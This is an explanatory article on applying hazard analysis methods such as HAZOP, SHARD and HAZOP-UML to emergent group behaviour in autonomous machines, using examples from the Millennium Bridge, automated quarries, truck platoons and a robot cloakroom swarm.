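# Hazard analysis of emergent behaviour in autonomous systems

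## What hazard analysis is and why emergent behaviour strains it

Hazard analysis means identifying the states of a system that could lead to harm before they do. One standard method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), came out of the chemical industry in the 1960s and has since spread to railways, medical devices and software. In a HAZOP, a team divides a design into parts and asks how each part might deviate from what the designers intended. Groups of autonomous machines, such as drone swarms or driverless quarry trucks, are hard to analyse this way because a group can become dangerous while every machine in it behaves as designed. The problem is older than autonomous machines, as the example of a footbridge shows.

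### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow pedestrian suspension bridge, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, as many as 2,000 at a time, and the deck swung from side to side when the crowd was large. Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, which engineered the bridge, described the day in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*. The swaying died down when people left or stood still, and it stopped growing once walkers struggled to stay upright and held on to the balustrades. The deck moved vertically no more than the design had predicted. The bridge closed on 12 June, and a $7 million retrofit followed.

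No component had failed. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* reports that the bridge's dynamics did not differ significantly from those of other footbridges of similar span, and *The London Millennium Footbridge*, the designers' own paper, rules out the bridge's technical innovations as the cause of the swaying. Film from 1975 shows the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a conventional road bridge, swaying in the same way under a crowd of demonstrators.

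Arup's engineers put crowds back on the closed bridge and measured what they did to it. On average each walker pushed sideways with a force proportional to the deck's sideways velocity, and in the direction of the movement. An ordinary damper pushes against a movement and drains energy from it. Walkers did the opposite, and Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith therefore call them "negative dampers". The arithmetic is short:

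total damping = *c* + *Ns*

Here *c* is the bridge's own damping, *N* is the number of people on it, and *s* is the average contribution of one walker, which is usually negative. The total damping reaches zero at the critical number *N* = −*c*/*s*. If each walker cancels one two-hundredth of the bridge's damping, 200 walkers cancel all of it. A chance sway dies away with fewer people than this and grows with more. To fix this, Arup raised *c*, mainly with 37 fluid dampers.

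Engineers disagree about why walkers push this way. Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith held that people find it more comfortable to fall into step with a moving deck, so their pushes add up. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that people start the swaying merely by keeping their balance, and that falling into step is a result of it. When two walkers' steps mirror each other on still ground, their sideways pushes cancel. If the deck shifts left under them, one walker's leg leans further and pushes harder while the other's stands straighter and pushes less, so their combined push is in the direction the deck is already moving. In their simulations the deck became unstable near the predicted number of walkers even when the walkers could not adjust their timing. Walkers with a strong tendency to synchronise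 did so only after the swaying had begun.

The results of these simulations scatter widely around the critical number, and experiments have not settled how real people place their feet on moving ground. But in its own crowd tests, Arup found no lower limit to the frequencies at which the effect occurs, which fits the balance account better. A designer who accepts the synchronisation account could approve a bridge that sways at 0.4 cycles a second without dampers, since hardly anyone would slow their steps enough to match it, whereas the balance account implies that this bridge needs dampers too.

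### Accident, hazard, cause and risk

An accident is an event that harms people, property or the environment. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that can lead to harm in unfavourable surroundings. On the footbridge, the hazard was a crowded deck swaying hard enough to throw people off balance, and the feared accident was a fall or a crush. The roughly 30 bridges that Belykh and colleagues list include one over the Bassac River in Cambodia, where swaying set off a panic in 2010 and hundreds of people died in the stampede. The cause of a hazard is whatever produces the dangerous state. On the footbridge, the cause was feedback between the walkers and the deck when more than the critical number of people were aboard.

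Risk is a measure of how serious a hazard is. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's HAZOP standard, treats the level of a risk as the combination of consequences and their likelihood. It defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", which is looser than the definition above and would cover both a tank of chlorine and the state in which the tank's valve is open.

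Identifying a hazard is a separate job from estimating its risk, and has to come first. A widely read engineer could have identified the footbridge hazard before 2000, because reports of sideways swaying under crowds went back to 1972. Estimating the risk would have been harder because, according to Fitzpatrick and Ridsdill Smith, none of the published descriptions gave the force. A failure to identify a hazard is harder to notice than a failure to estimate its risk, because nobody assigns a likelihood to an unlisted hazard and the table of risks looks just as complete without it.

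### A classic HAZOP

HAZOP began at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), whose plants were growing fast in the 1960s and often had trouble starting up. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, describes one that took about three years to reach full capacity and another that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. According to The Chemical Engineer's article *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager named Ken Gee spent three days a week for four months applying "critical examination", a technique for questioning management decisions, to the design of a phenol plant. Crawley dates this work to 1964, but Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides on HAZOP, *Risk Assessment*, give 1963. ICI tried out the developed method on a boiler plant in 1968, and the first guide was published in 1977. The current standard is the second edition of IEC 61882, published in 2016.

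The first edition of the standard, IEC (2001), recommended a team of at least four people and rarely more than seven, because a larger team works more slowly. The team includes designers, operators, any specialists the plant requires, a recorder who takes the minutes, and a leader from outside the design team. Crawley wants the leader to provoke discussion and never to supply the answer, even after seeing the same fault elsewhere, because that discourages the others. He also warns that mental fatigue can overtake a team within five minutes, and says the leader should then stop, even halfway through an item. Haugen and Rausand limit a session to two hours.

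Before the meetings, someone divides the drawings into nodes. A node is a place in the process, such as a pump, a vessel or a length of pipe. In a written procedure, it can be a single step. For each node, the team writes down the design intent, which is what should happen there, with figures where they exist. The team then combines a parameter, such as flow, pressure or temperature, with a guide word, and the combination suggests a deviation from the design intent. IEC gives seven basic guide words, and the examples below follow Haugen and Rausand.

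| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | None of the intent happens | No flow when production should be running |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | Temperature higher than the design allows |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Pressure lower than normal |
| AS WELL AS | Something additional happens | Other valves close at the same time |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | Only part of the system shuts down |
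| REVERSE | The logical opposite happens | Back-flow during shutdown |
| OTHER THAN | Something else happens instead | Liquid in the gas piping |

Four more guide words, EARLY, LATE, BEFORE and AFTER, deal with timing and order. Many combinations of guide word and parameter are meaningless, such as REVERSE temperature, and the leader usually removes them beforehand.

For every deviation that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow, notes the safeguards already in place and decides whether they are enough. Suppose a control valve should pass 40 litres of solvent a minute from a storage tank into a mixing vessel. With MORE and flow, the row might read like this:

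| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference number | 12 |
| Guide word | MORE |
| Deviation | More than 40 litres a minute through the valve |
| Possible causes | Control fault holds the valve open; higher pressure on the supply side; cross-connection with another line |
| Consequences | Vessel overfills; flammable solvent reaches the floor |
| Safeguards | High-level alarm in the control room |
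| Actions required | Add a shut-off that works independently of the valve's controller |
| Action allocated to | Instrument engineer |

The team has worked backward from the deviation to its causes and forward to its consequences. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older related method, starts from a broken component and works only forward. Every entry in the row also depends on the figure of 40 litres, because MORE is defined only relative to a stated intent.

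### Autonomous systems and emergence

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for a task without step-by-step human direction. Several such systems, built and operated independently, may work together as a system of systems, as excavators, trucks and crushers do in an automated quarry. A swarm consists of many similar robots that coordinate through local sensing and communication, without a central controller.

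Emergent behaviour arises from interactions among a system's parts, and nobody specified it in any one of them. Designers often aim for it, as when a swarm spreads out to search a field. Kaloudi and Li call the unwanted kind "emergent misbehavior" in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* (2021), and give the Millennium Bridge as one example.

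How predictable emergent behaviour is depends on how a system's parts affect one another. Jochen Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* (2005) sorts emergence into four types by the kind of feedback involved.

| Type | Feedback | Example | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, simple | None from the whole to its parts | A clock showing the time; the pressure of a gas | Yes |
| II, weak | The whole acts back on its parts, amplifying or damping what they do | A nuclear chain reaction | In principle, though not in every detail |
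| III, multiple | Many loops at once, often with learning | Opinion bubbles on a social network | No, or chaotic |
| IV, strong | Feedback between whole systems, giving rise to a new level with its own laws | The appearance of life or of culture | Not even in principle |

The footbridge belongs to type II. Each walker moves the deck a little, the deck moves all the walkers, and the walkers need not notice one another. It is also the unstable variety, in which feedback amplifies the behaviour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) identifies this variety as the one that usually does damage, and gives the example of language models that train on one another's errors until all of them get worse.

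The boundary between the first two types is less clear than it looks in the table. Fromm classes avalanches as type I, even though each grain sets off its neighbour, because the avalanche as a whole does not in turn affect the grains. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) uses a simpler test, under which behaviour is type I if the change in a robot's state depends only on its own state, its inputs and the time, and type II if it also depends on the states of other robots. Any two machines that steer around each other are type II by this test, so it is more useful for deciding whether a group needs to be analysed as a group.

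Kaloudi and Li confine their risk analysis to types I and II because these can be predicted at least in principle. The restriction is reasonable, but robots that learn while they work drift into type III and so fall outside the analysis. However, a hazard analyst needs much less than a full prediction. To identify a hazard, it is enough to show that the group can reach a dangerous state, and roughly under what conditions. For example, the critical number of pedestrians on the bridge can be calculated from the bridge's damping and the average effect of one walker, without predicting where each person will step.

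### Hazards without a faulty part

A HAZOP of the Millennium Bridge could have taken the centre span as the node, sideways movement as the parameter and MORE as the guide word. A competent team would have recorded that deviation, but it would probably have listed high wind, a damaged cable or a loose bearing as the causes. The real cause was people walking across the bridge, which a HAZOP would record as the design intent.

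A group of machines can create a hazard even when no single machine deviates from its design intent. Suppose thirty delivery robots share a hospital corridor, and each one stops when another comes within a metre. One afternoon several meet near a fire door, those behind them stop as well, and the door is blocked. A team that examined a single robot would have considered NO stop and LATE stop and found good safeguards against both, but neither deviation occurred, because every robot stopped when it should have. To catch the jam, the team would have needed a node for the whole group and a design intent for it, perhaps "the robots never block a fire door for more than ten seconds". Design files seldom include an intent for the group, because the engineers designed a single robot and the group formed only when the hospital bought thirty.

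In the first edition of its HAZOP standard, published in 2001, IEC warned that the method examines the parts of a system individually, although a serious hazard sometimes involves several parts interacting, and that a team considers only what appears on the design drawings. IEC suggested event trees and fault trees for analysing interactions. Both are good at tracing an event's causes or consequences, but only after someone has thought of the event. According to the current edition, most documented design intents also cover only basic functions under normal operating conditions.

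The University of York's guidance for robots, *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* (2021), goes further. It tells analysts to examine a machine's normal behaviour as well as its deviations, and to ask whether something harmless to the machine itself could provoke another machine or a person into doing something dangerous. HAZOP may need extra guide words for this, and may have to be supplemented with simulation. Engineers have since applied guide words to the messages between machines, and have used simulated runs to compute how far a group's behaviour departs from that of its members. Others use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for commands that are correct in themselves but unsafe in the situation where they arrive. All of these methods still depend on somebody writing down what the group as a whole should do.

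## Describing the system and stating what the group should do

Before analysing a group of machines, the team needs a description of how the machines affect one another and a design intent for both the individual machine and the group. For a single quarry truck, the intent might be "follow the assigned track and stop for obstacles". For the fleet, it might be "two trucks never meet on the one-lane ramp". As with the delivery robots at the fire door, the fleet can fail to meet its intent even when every truck meets its own.

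### Where the system ends

Analysts usually draw the boundary around one machine. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, limits the "item" under analysis to a single vehicle, as Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat note in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems* (2020). According to Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), designers of fault-tolerant drones do much the same. A drone with a fault it cannot handle lands on its own, which meets its own design intent. If this happens during a search for a missing person, the other drones do not detect its absence, and its share of the ground goes unsearched.

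Giacomossi and colleagues propose a separate hardware monitor on each drone, which broadcasts the drone's health so that others can take over its tasks. They begin with hazards for the whole swarm, including a collision of several drones, for which they set a target of fewer than one in a billion flight hours. But all three formal rules they derive for the monitor guard against the crash of a single drone, which illustrates how easily an analysis that starts with the group can shift to the individual machine. The design has not been flight-tested.

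An existing hazard analysis method can sometimes be used with a wider system boundary. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) applies the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 to a depot where delivery vehicles drive themselves between washing, charging and loading. It counts the depot's sensors, its computers and the operator's interface as part of the system, and divides six safety goals between the vehicles and the infrastructure.

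In *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025), the analyst picks one level to start from, treats everything else as environment, and then repeats the analysis one level up or down. The repetition matters because an analyst who starts with one truck and stops there treats the other trucks as part of the environment, like the weather.

### Layers, messages and states

Baumgart and colleagues developed a description called SafeSoS for an automated quarry. Driverless haulers carry crushed rock from a movable crusher to a stationary one, and people drive the excavator and wheel loader that fill the haulers. SafeSoS has three levels, each with a structural and a behavioural part.

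| Level | Structure | Behaviour | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro: the whole site | Member machines, other vehicles that might enter, staff, visitors, rescue crews, weather | Use cases; site states such as morning start-up; emergency stop and recovery | Stakeholders and developers, in interviews and brainstorming meetings |
| Meso: between machines | Participating machines, servers and communication channels | Messages, human actions, and how one machine's state depends on another's | System designers and safety engineers |
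| Micro: one machine | Internal parts that matter to the group, such as the remote emergency stop | Timing, states and messages | System developers, with help from safety engineers |

The group's intent should be stated at the macro level. Working at this level also leads analysts to consider who else might drive into the zone, which a list of machines would not. Baumgart and colleagues warn that the haulers may not detect an unknown vehicle there, which could lead to a fatal accident. They say the process helped them find risks they might otherwise have missed, but they did not compare it with an analysis without the layers.

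For the middle level they tried written use cases and several kinds of diagram, and settled on sequence diagrams. A sequence diagram has one line for each participant, with messages as arrows between the lines. In *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat use them to compare two ways of taking a hauler out of the fleet so that a person can drive it by remote control:

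- In the first design, the remote control asks the fleet control server for the hauler. The server removes it from the fleet, informs the hauler and sends an acknowledgement, and only then does the remote control connect to the hauler.
- In the second, the remote control asks the hauler directly, and the hauler asks the server to release it.

In both designs, the server releases control of the hauler a moment before the remote control takes over. Each controller's emergency button stops only the machines connected to it, so the hauler may have no working emergency stop during this gap.

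Baumgart and colleagues deliberately keep these diagrams small by drawing lines only for whole systems and arrows only for essential messages. As a result, the diagrams do not show whether a hauler is in automatic or manual mode, and a failure that spreads through systems outside the diagram is hard to find.

Kihlström, Hause and Fröberg (2023), in *Using the Unified Architecture Framework to Perform Hazard Analysis*, describe a truck platoon, a convoy in which trucks drive very close together under the control of the one in front. They use an architecture framework, a standard set of linked views of one model, so the hazard table and the diagrams share the same data and stay consistent. Their main view is a state machine, which lists the conditions a truck can be in and the events that move it from one to another. It covers leading, following and asking to join, because any truck may change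 roles. A single state machine contains a very large number of possible sequences, and they argue that analysts who draw only the sequences will struggle to keep them consistent. They did not test this, but drawing every sequence seems impractical when trucks can join, leave and split the platoon.

The analysis was meant to find hazards that arise without a fault in any truck. One such hazard occurs on hills. A truck that holds 25 metres a second climbs a 200-metre slope in eight seconds. If the truck behind it manages only 20 metres a second, it covers 160 metres in that time, and a 40-metre gap opens between them. Other vehicles can pull into the gap, and the leader may then lose control of the platoon.

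Kihlström and colleagues worked out the gap from engine power and gradient before they drew the state machine. Diagrams of messages and states are poor at showing such physical effects. The walkers on the Millennium Bridge affected one another through the deck, but a sequence diagram of their crossing would have shown no messages between them. An analyst should therefore also list what the machines physically share, such as a road, floor space or a radio channel.

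### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

For swarms, the fullest guidance on group-level intent comes from engineers at Bristol and York. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted York's guidance on assuring machine learning into a process for assuring emergent behaviour. It has six stages, and a team can return to earlier ones when a problem turns up:

1. **Scoping.** The team identifies the swarm's hazards, describes the robots and their surroundings, and states what the group should achieve.
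2. **Safety requirements.** It turns the hazards into measurable limits, and checks these by expert review and simulation.
3. **Data.** It decides on test conditions and measurements, and on what each robot may know, for example only the data of robots within five metres.
4. **Modelling.** It designs rules for the individual robot that should produce the intended group behaviour.
5. **Verification.** It checks that behaviour against the requirements, using simulation, physical tests or probabilistic models.
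6. **Deployment.** It installs the swarm, logs the differences it expects between testing and reality, and tests again in realistic conditions with a way to shut down every robot.

Each stage also contributes part of the safety case, the documented argument that the swarm is safe enough.

The example throughout is a cloakroom at public events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where robots store and fetch coats in small containers. Abeywickrama and colleagues trace a fault from one robot to its neighbourhood and then to the swarm. A robot whose motor fails in a passage becomes an obstacle, the robots near it give way and bunch up, and the passage closes. The safety requirement applies to the swarm as a whole, so it covers every fault whose effects could reach the swarm.

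Abeywickrama and colleagues admit that a straight chain is a simplification. Winter, Downer and colleagues (2024), several of whom also worked on AERoS, go further in *Applying the "SOTEC" framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* and list AERoS among the approaches that rely too much on chains starting with a failed robot. The objection is sound, but it undermines the chain more than the requirements. A limit on how many robots may stand still applies whether a jam began with a dead motor or with healthy robots that kept giving way to each other.

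### Requirements that a swarm can break

The cloakroom requirements specify counts and limits rather than vague aims such as "The robots should not get in the way". That aim is useless as a design intent, because nobody could prove that a swarm had violated it.

| Vague intent | Requirement in AERoS | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Robots do not crash | Fewer than one high-impact collision, meaning above 0.5 metres a second, in a day of faultless operation | One collision at 0.6 metres a second |
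| Robots do not jam | Under 10% of robots stationary outside the delivery site at any time, where stationary means no movement for over ten seconds | Two robots out of 20 standing still together |
| Robots do not crowd people | Together, the robots come within two metres of a human fewer than ten times in 1,000 seconds of faultless operation | The tenth approach, by any robot |
| Robots do not pester guests | Only one robot at a time may ask a guest for input | A second robot asks while the first is waiting |

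The collision requirement sets a speed, a period and a condition, so a tester knows what to count and for how long. The jam requirement must first define "stationary", because robots that pause for a second to let others pass are doing what they should. The limit on approaches applies only to the group as a whole, since ten robots might exceed it by each passing a guest once, even though no single robot would have done anything wrong.

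Abeywickrama and colleagues also set separate limits for operation with faults, since a large swarm will often have some broken robots. One limit allows fewer than two high-impact collisions in a day of faulty operation, which is easy to check. Another allows such collisions to rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the swarm loses communication. Despite its apparent precision, this limit can't be applied to a swarm that meets the faultless requirement, because that swarm has no high-impact collisions in a day and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

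Abeywickrama and colleagues chose the limits by considering the hazards, the available measurements, and what was realistic for these robots. A realistic limit may not be safe, so someone still has to argue that 10% is low enough. The 10% rule also does not account for where the robots are, so nine robots in a swarm of 100 could park across a fire exit and still satisfy it. *AERoS* lists blocked paths as a hazard, but none of its example requirements mentions an exit.

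### What simulation and real robots tested

A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team then checked all but one of them in Gazebo, a 3D robot simulator, using an exact replica of its four-by-four-metre laboratory. The exception was the requirement that people carry devices that reveal their location to the robots. This is a serious omission, because the speed limits near people work only if the robots know where the people are. A replica of a small laboratory also leaves out the crowd and the building. Winter and colleagues mention guests who do not queue where they should, guests without a suitable phone, and wet coats that drip on the floor. They also mention a robot that swerves by 30 centimetres in simulation but only ten in reality.

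The team's next paper, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024), added the missing fire-exit rule and tested it on real robots. No robot may enter a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres in front of the exit, and at most one robot at a time may enter the amber zone around it, which is half a metre wide. Five robots had to find and deliver three carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square. Each trial lasted 200 seconds, and the team ran 1,000 in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with physical robots.

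The swarm broke the rule at every level of testing. In the physical trials, a robot was in the red zone for 73 seconds on average, compared with 46 in the detailed simulation, and more than one robot occupied the amber zone for 44 seconds, compared with 11. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only five physical trials and the cameras sometimes lost track of a robot, but the swarm did break the rule. The robots search by wandering at random, and the coloured tape on the floor had no effect on them. The group was meant to behave a certain way around the exit, but no robot had a rule that would produce that behaviour. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon at the exit and redesigning the robots to avoid it.

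Other members of the AERoS team have since widened the description to include people and organisations. Winter and colleagues examined 24 ways the cloakroom could fail, many of them outside the robots. In one, a lone operator misses a warning after nine hours on duty. In another, the company rewards the number of containers collected, so staff put each item in its own container. The scenarios are plausible, but they depend on the imagination of one researcher and a few engineers, and the swarm had not yet been used at a real event. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole life cycle of a swarm and shows where ethical checks belong.

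The robots may also change. *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications* (Hauert, 2026) argues for swarms of specialised robots that share information globally or nearly so. The cloakroom description assumes that each robot knows only about its neighbours. If robots can share data across the whole swarm, a fault such as a wrong message could reach all of them at once instead of spreading from robot to neighbourhood to swarm.

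### Changing members and several owners

A description of the system can be out of date a month after the team writes it. At the quarry, the number of machines, the routes and the loading points all change, and Baumgart and colleagues warn that any of these changes may mean revisiting the safety arguments. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, a thesis on groups with open membership, traces the problem to existing methods of safety assurance, which rely on the system being fully specified and configured before the assessment.

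Even a numerical requirement can mean different things for groups of different sizes. Under the 10% rule, one robot in a swarm of 20 may stand still outside the delivery site. In the five-robot trials none could, because one robot is 20% of the swarm. The intent should therefore state the range of group sizes it applies to and, for groups that form on the move, which machines may join. Svenson and Axelsson, in *Initiation and Formation of Constellations in Systems of Systems*, use "constellation" for a set of machines that collaborates on a task, and one system of systems may contain several at a time. For a platoon, which is a simple constellation, the intent needs to state a maximum length. Kihlström and colleagues point out that a safe length can become unsafe when the traffic or the road changes.

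Who can write the group's intent depends on who owns the machines. A quarry company can write one for its own site. Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, describes coalitions in which organisations cooperate without formal governance and each manages its own system. In a coalition, one owner's changes can disrupt everyone else's machines, and nobody has the authority to set a limit for the group. Trucks in a platoon may come from different manufacturers and work for rival firms, but the leader needs correct figures for each truck's weight, power and braking distance to set a safe gap. Kihlström and colleagues conclude that platooning needs detailed standards and regular inspections by the authorities.

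Documents for existing systems often describe them only as stand-alone products, according to *System-of-Systems Viewpoint for System Architecture Documentation* (2018). Abeywickrama and colleagues looked for swarm-level safety requirements and found the same limitation in ISO's standards for service and industrial robots. An analyst who receives only documents that cover machines individually has to draft the group's intent before the first meeting and get every owner to agree to it.

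## Applying guide words to interactions between machines

A message from one machine to another has a design intent, just as the flow through a pipe does. A particular sender should deliver particular content to a particular receiver at the right time. A HAZOP team can therefore look for deviations from that intent. The guide words need adjusting first, because they were meant for quantities such as flow and pressure. It is unclear, for example, what MORE would mean for the message "I have stopped".

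### From pipes to software

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, developed SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version of HAZOP for software. SHARD treats every transfer of information as a service that one part of a system provides to another. Its guide words come from research on how computer systems fail. The quarry examples below are illustrations.

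| Guide word | Deviation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OMISSION | The message never arrives | A truck gets no stop command |
| COMMISSION | A message arrives when none should | A truck gets an order to dump its load on the road |
| EARLY | The message arrives too soon | "Ramp clear" arrives while another truck is still on the ramp |
| LATE | The message arrives too late | The stop command arrives after the truck has entered the ramp |
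| VALUE | The content is wrong | The reported position is 20 metres off |

Pumfrey at first gave analysts a longer list, with separate guide words for each combination of communication protocol and data type. In a trial on an aircraft's test and maintenance system, a team of five kept revising this list and had to go back over pages they had already finished. In two days they agreed on the analysis of only seven data flows, although they confirmed a hazard that an earlier analysis had missed. Afterwards they said they would have preferred only the basic words. Pumfrey concluded that guide words serve mainly to start a discussion and that a team must be free to interpret them.

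Another trial involved two missile launchers, one at each end of a frigate. Either launcher could fire safely alone, but missiles fired at the same moment could cross paths above the ship, so the launchers exchanged messages to prevent this. Pumfrey had no prior knowledge of the system, but participants in the first day's meeting quickly identified the backup data link and the switch to it after a hardware failure as weak points. The company's engineers had already reached the same conclusion. It probably helped that the designers had written down what the two launchers must never do together.

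### Robots working with people

In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) starts from diagrams that engineers already draw in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software and systems. The guide words apply to messages in sequence diagrams, transitions in state machines, and conditions in use cases. A use case describes a task and what must be true before, during and after it.

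One of the robots was MIRAS, a motorised walker that helps frail patients stand up. Before it starts, the battery must hold enough charge to raise the patient and lower them again. With the guide word NO, the robot starts with too little charge and stops partway, and the patient may fall. The analyst recommended calculating the worst-case power consumption beforehand. With OTHER THAN, the robot wrongly detects a low battery and does not start, which confuses the patient but needs no action.

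Guiochet reports three projects, each with a different analyst. The table adds together the deviations from use cases and messages.

| Project | Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations the analyst could interpret | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS | Mobile arm in a factory | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| MIRAS | Robotic walker | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| SAPHARI | Mobile arm that moves boxes of parts | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

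Each study took one person less than half a month, and experts then reviewed the results. The SAPHARI analyst interpreted the fewest deviations but found the most hazards, so the number of completed rows is a poor measure of an analysis. Hazard counts also depend partly on wording. For example, the MIRAS list has separate entries for falls that the robot causes and falls that it does not cause.

For MIRAS, Guiochet compared the HAZOP-UML results with those of an earlier workshop between a safety analyst and robotics experts. HAZOP-UML identified all six hazards from the workshop and ten more, including a robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Analysing the state machine added no hazards to those found using the other diagrams.

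HAZOP-UML also has guide words for the sender and receiver of a message. They cover messages that go to the wrong machine or to too many machines, and messages whose sender and receiver are swapped. These are the most useful guide words for a group of machines, but the PHRIENDS analyst never used them because that project had only one robot and one person.

### Perception, decisions and learned components

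A message can arrive on time and intact but still be false if the sender has misread its surroundings. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, found SHARD's guide words too simple for camera images and returned to the HAZOP list. In their version, NO means that the system misses an object, and AS WELL AS means that it detects one that is not there. OTHER THAN covers wrong classifications, such as when a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light.

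They also added the guide word INTERMITTENT, for an object that the system detects, loses and detects again, or keeps reclassifying. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software repeatedly reclassified her. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so at one point it predicted she would travel along the turning lanes rather than across the road.

A machine can make an unsafe decision even when its beliefs about the world are correct. Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid (2022) studied small robots that deliver packages in a university building in *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems*. For each decision, they listed what was true, what the robot believed and what it could do, then worked out the result of every combination. If a robot correctly believes that it is approaching a blind corner with an object in its path but keeps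 its speed, it may collide with the object. Stopping suddenly because it wrongly believes there is a blind corner could also be dangerous.

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, extend the analysis to how a machine-learning model is developed. Their example is an underwater vehicle that must find its dock. They apply guide words to the vehicle, to the development of its object detector and to the detector's layers. WRONG label, for instance, means that someone mislabelled the training images, which makes the detector less accurate. They also add PERTURBED, for data that an attacker has altered. The example shows how the method works, but they did not test whether it finds more than an ordinary HAZOP would. The method is still relevant to groups of machines, because machines that share one trained model also share its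 mistakes.

### The quarry worksheet

In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat applied guide words to a whole electric quarry, similar to the one Baumgart and colleagues described. In their quarry, the excavator feeds the primary crusher, and the haulers load either from the crusher's conveyor belt or from a wheel loader. A site management system assigns missions to the haulers and keeps them apart, and the site has places for charging and parking.

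The machines depend on one another at many points. The wheel loader calls a hauler, which reports back when it arrives. The primary crusher pauses while the next hauler moves under the belt, and if the crusher jams or the hauler takes too long, the excavator must stop digging.

The analysis covers eight systems and their subsystems. Ul Muram and colleagues use nine rows of guide words, some of which combine several words with similar meanings:

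| Guide words | Meaning |
|---|---|
| LATE | The message comes too late to use |
| EARLY | The message comes too early to use |
| NO, NOT, NONE, OMISSION | There is no message or no interaction |
| MORE | The message goes to too many receivers, or contains too much or repeated information |
| LESS, PART OF | The message goes to too few receivers, or contains too little information |
| INCORRECT, OTHER THAN | The message is wrong, or the opposite of the intended activity takes place |
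| BEFORE, AFTER | Messages or events come in the wrong order |
| SLOWER, FASTER | An activity has the wrong timing |
| REVERSE | The sender and receiver have changed places |

They combined these with parameters such as speed and position, and with the messages, inputs, outputs and paths they had listed. They left out combinations that made no sense, and for the rest recorded causes, consequences and recommendations. Three of the rows on communication, slightly shortened, are:

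| Column | H01 | H03 | H06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide word | LATE | MORE | OTHER THAN |
| Deviation | The position of the wheel loader or primary crusher arrives late | The site management system receives a message twice | A mission goes to the wrong hauler |
| Cause | Tampering with the link, downtime or loss of the GPS signal | A hauler keeps sending the same message | A person gives a wrong command, or the system fails to detect a command |
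| Consequence | The hauler comes too close to other machines | The hauler comes too close to machines or people | The hauler enters an area where people are working and may injure or kill someone |
| Recommendation | Install short-range radio units along the road | Give some messages priority over others | Use an efficient network protocol |

The deviations are well chosen, but the recommendations do not always deal with the causes. Roadside radios would help when the main link is down, but would not by themselves replace a lost GPS signal. In H06, an efficient protocol would not stop the mission from going to the wrong hauler. It would be better for the operator to confirm which hauler should go, or for the hauler to refuse any route through an area where people are working.

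H03 omits the step that links the repeated message to the hauler coming too close. The repeats may delay newer position reports, in which case giving those reports priority would make sense. A reviewer can check this only if the worksheet records the intermediate steps.

### How the table grows

Suppose that any of ten machines can send messages to any other. Each has nine possible receivers, which makes 90 ordered pairs. The order matters because a late message from the loader to a hauler is a different problem from a late message from the hauler to the loader. With the quarry's nine rows of guide words and five parameters, such as position, speed, route, load and battery level, the table has

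10 × 9 × 9 × 5 = 4,050 cells.

With 20 machines it has 17,100, since doubling the number of machines roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

The time needed to fill in 4,050 cells depends on how much thought each one gets. One person working at the pace of Guiochet's SAPHARI analyst would need less than a month. Pumfrey and another researcher spent about 300 hours on 73 deviations in a computer-assisted braking system. At that pace, one person would need more than eight years to fill in the table. Their 300 hours included redesigning the system and repeating much of the analysis, while the SAPHARI analyst set aside 94% of deviations without interpreting them.

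Each of these cells covers a pair of machines. Ten machines also form 120 groups of three, which would add 5,400 cells with the same guide words and parameters. In total, they form 1,013 groups of two or more. For the thirty hospital robots in the earlier example, the table of pairs alone would have 39,150 cells, and none would describe several robots blocking a fire door together.

### What pruning can lose

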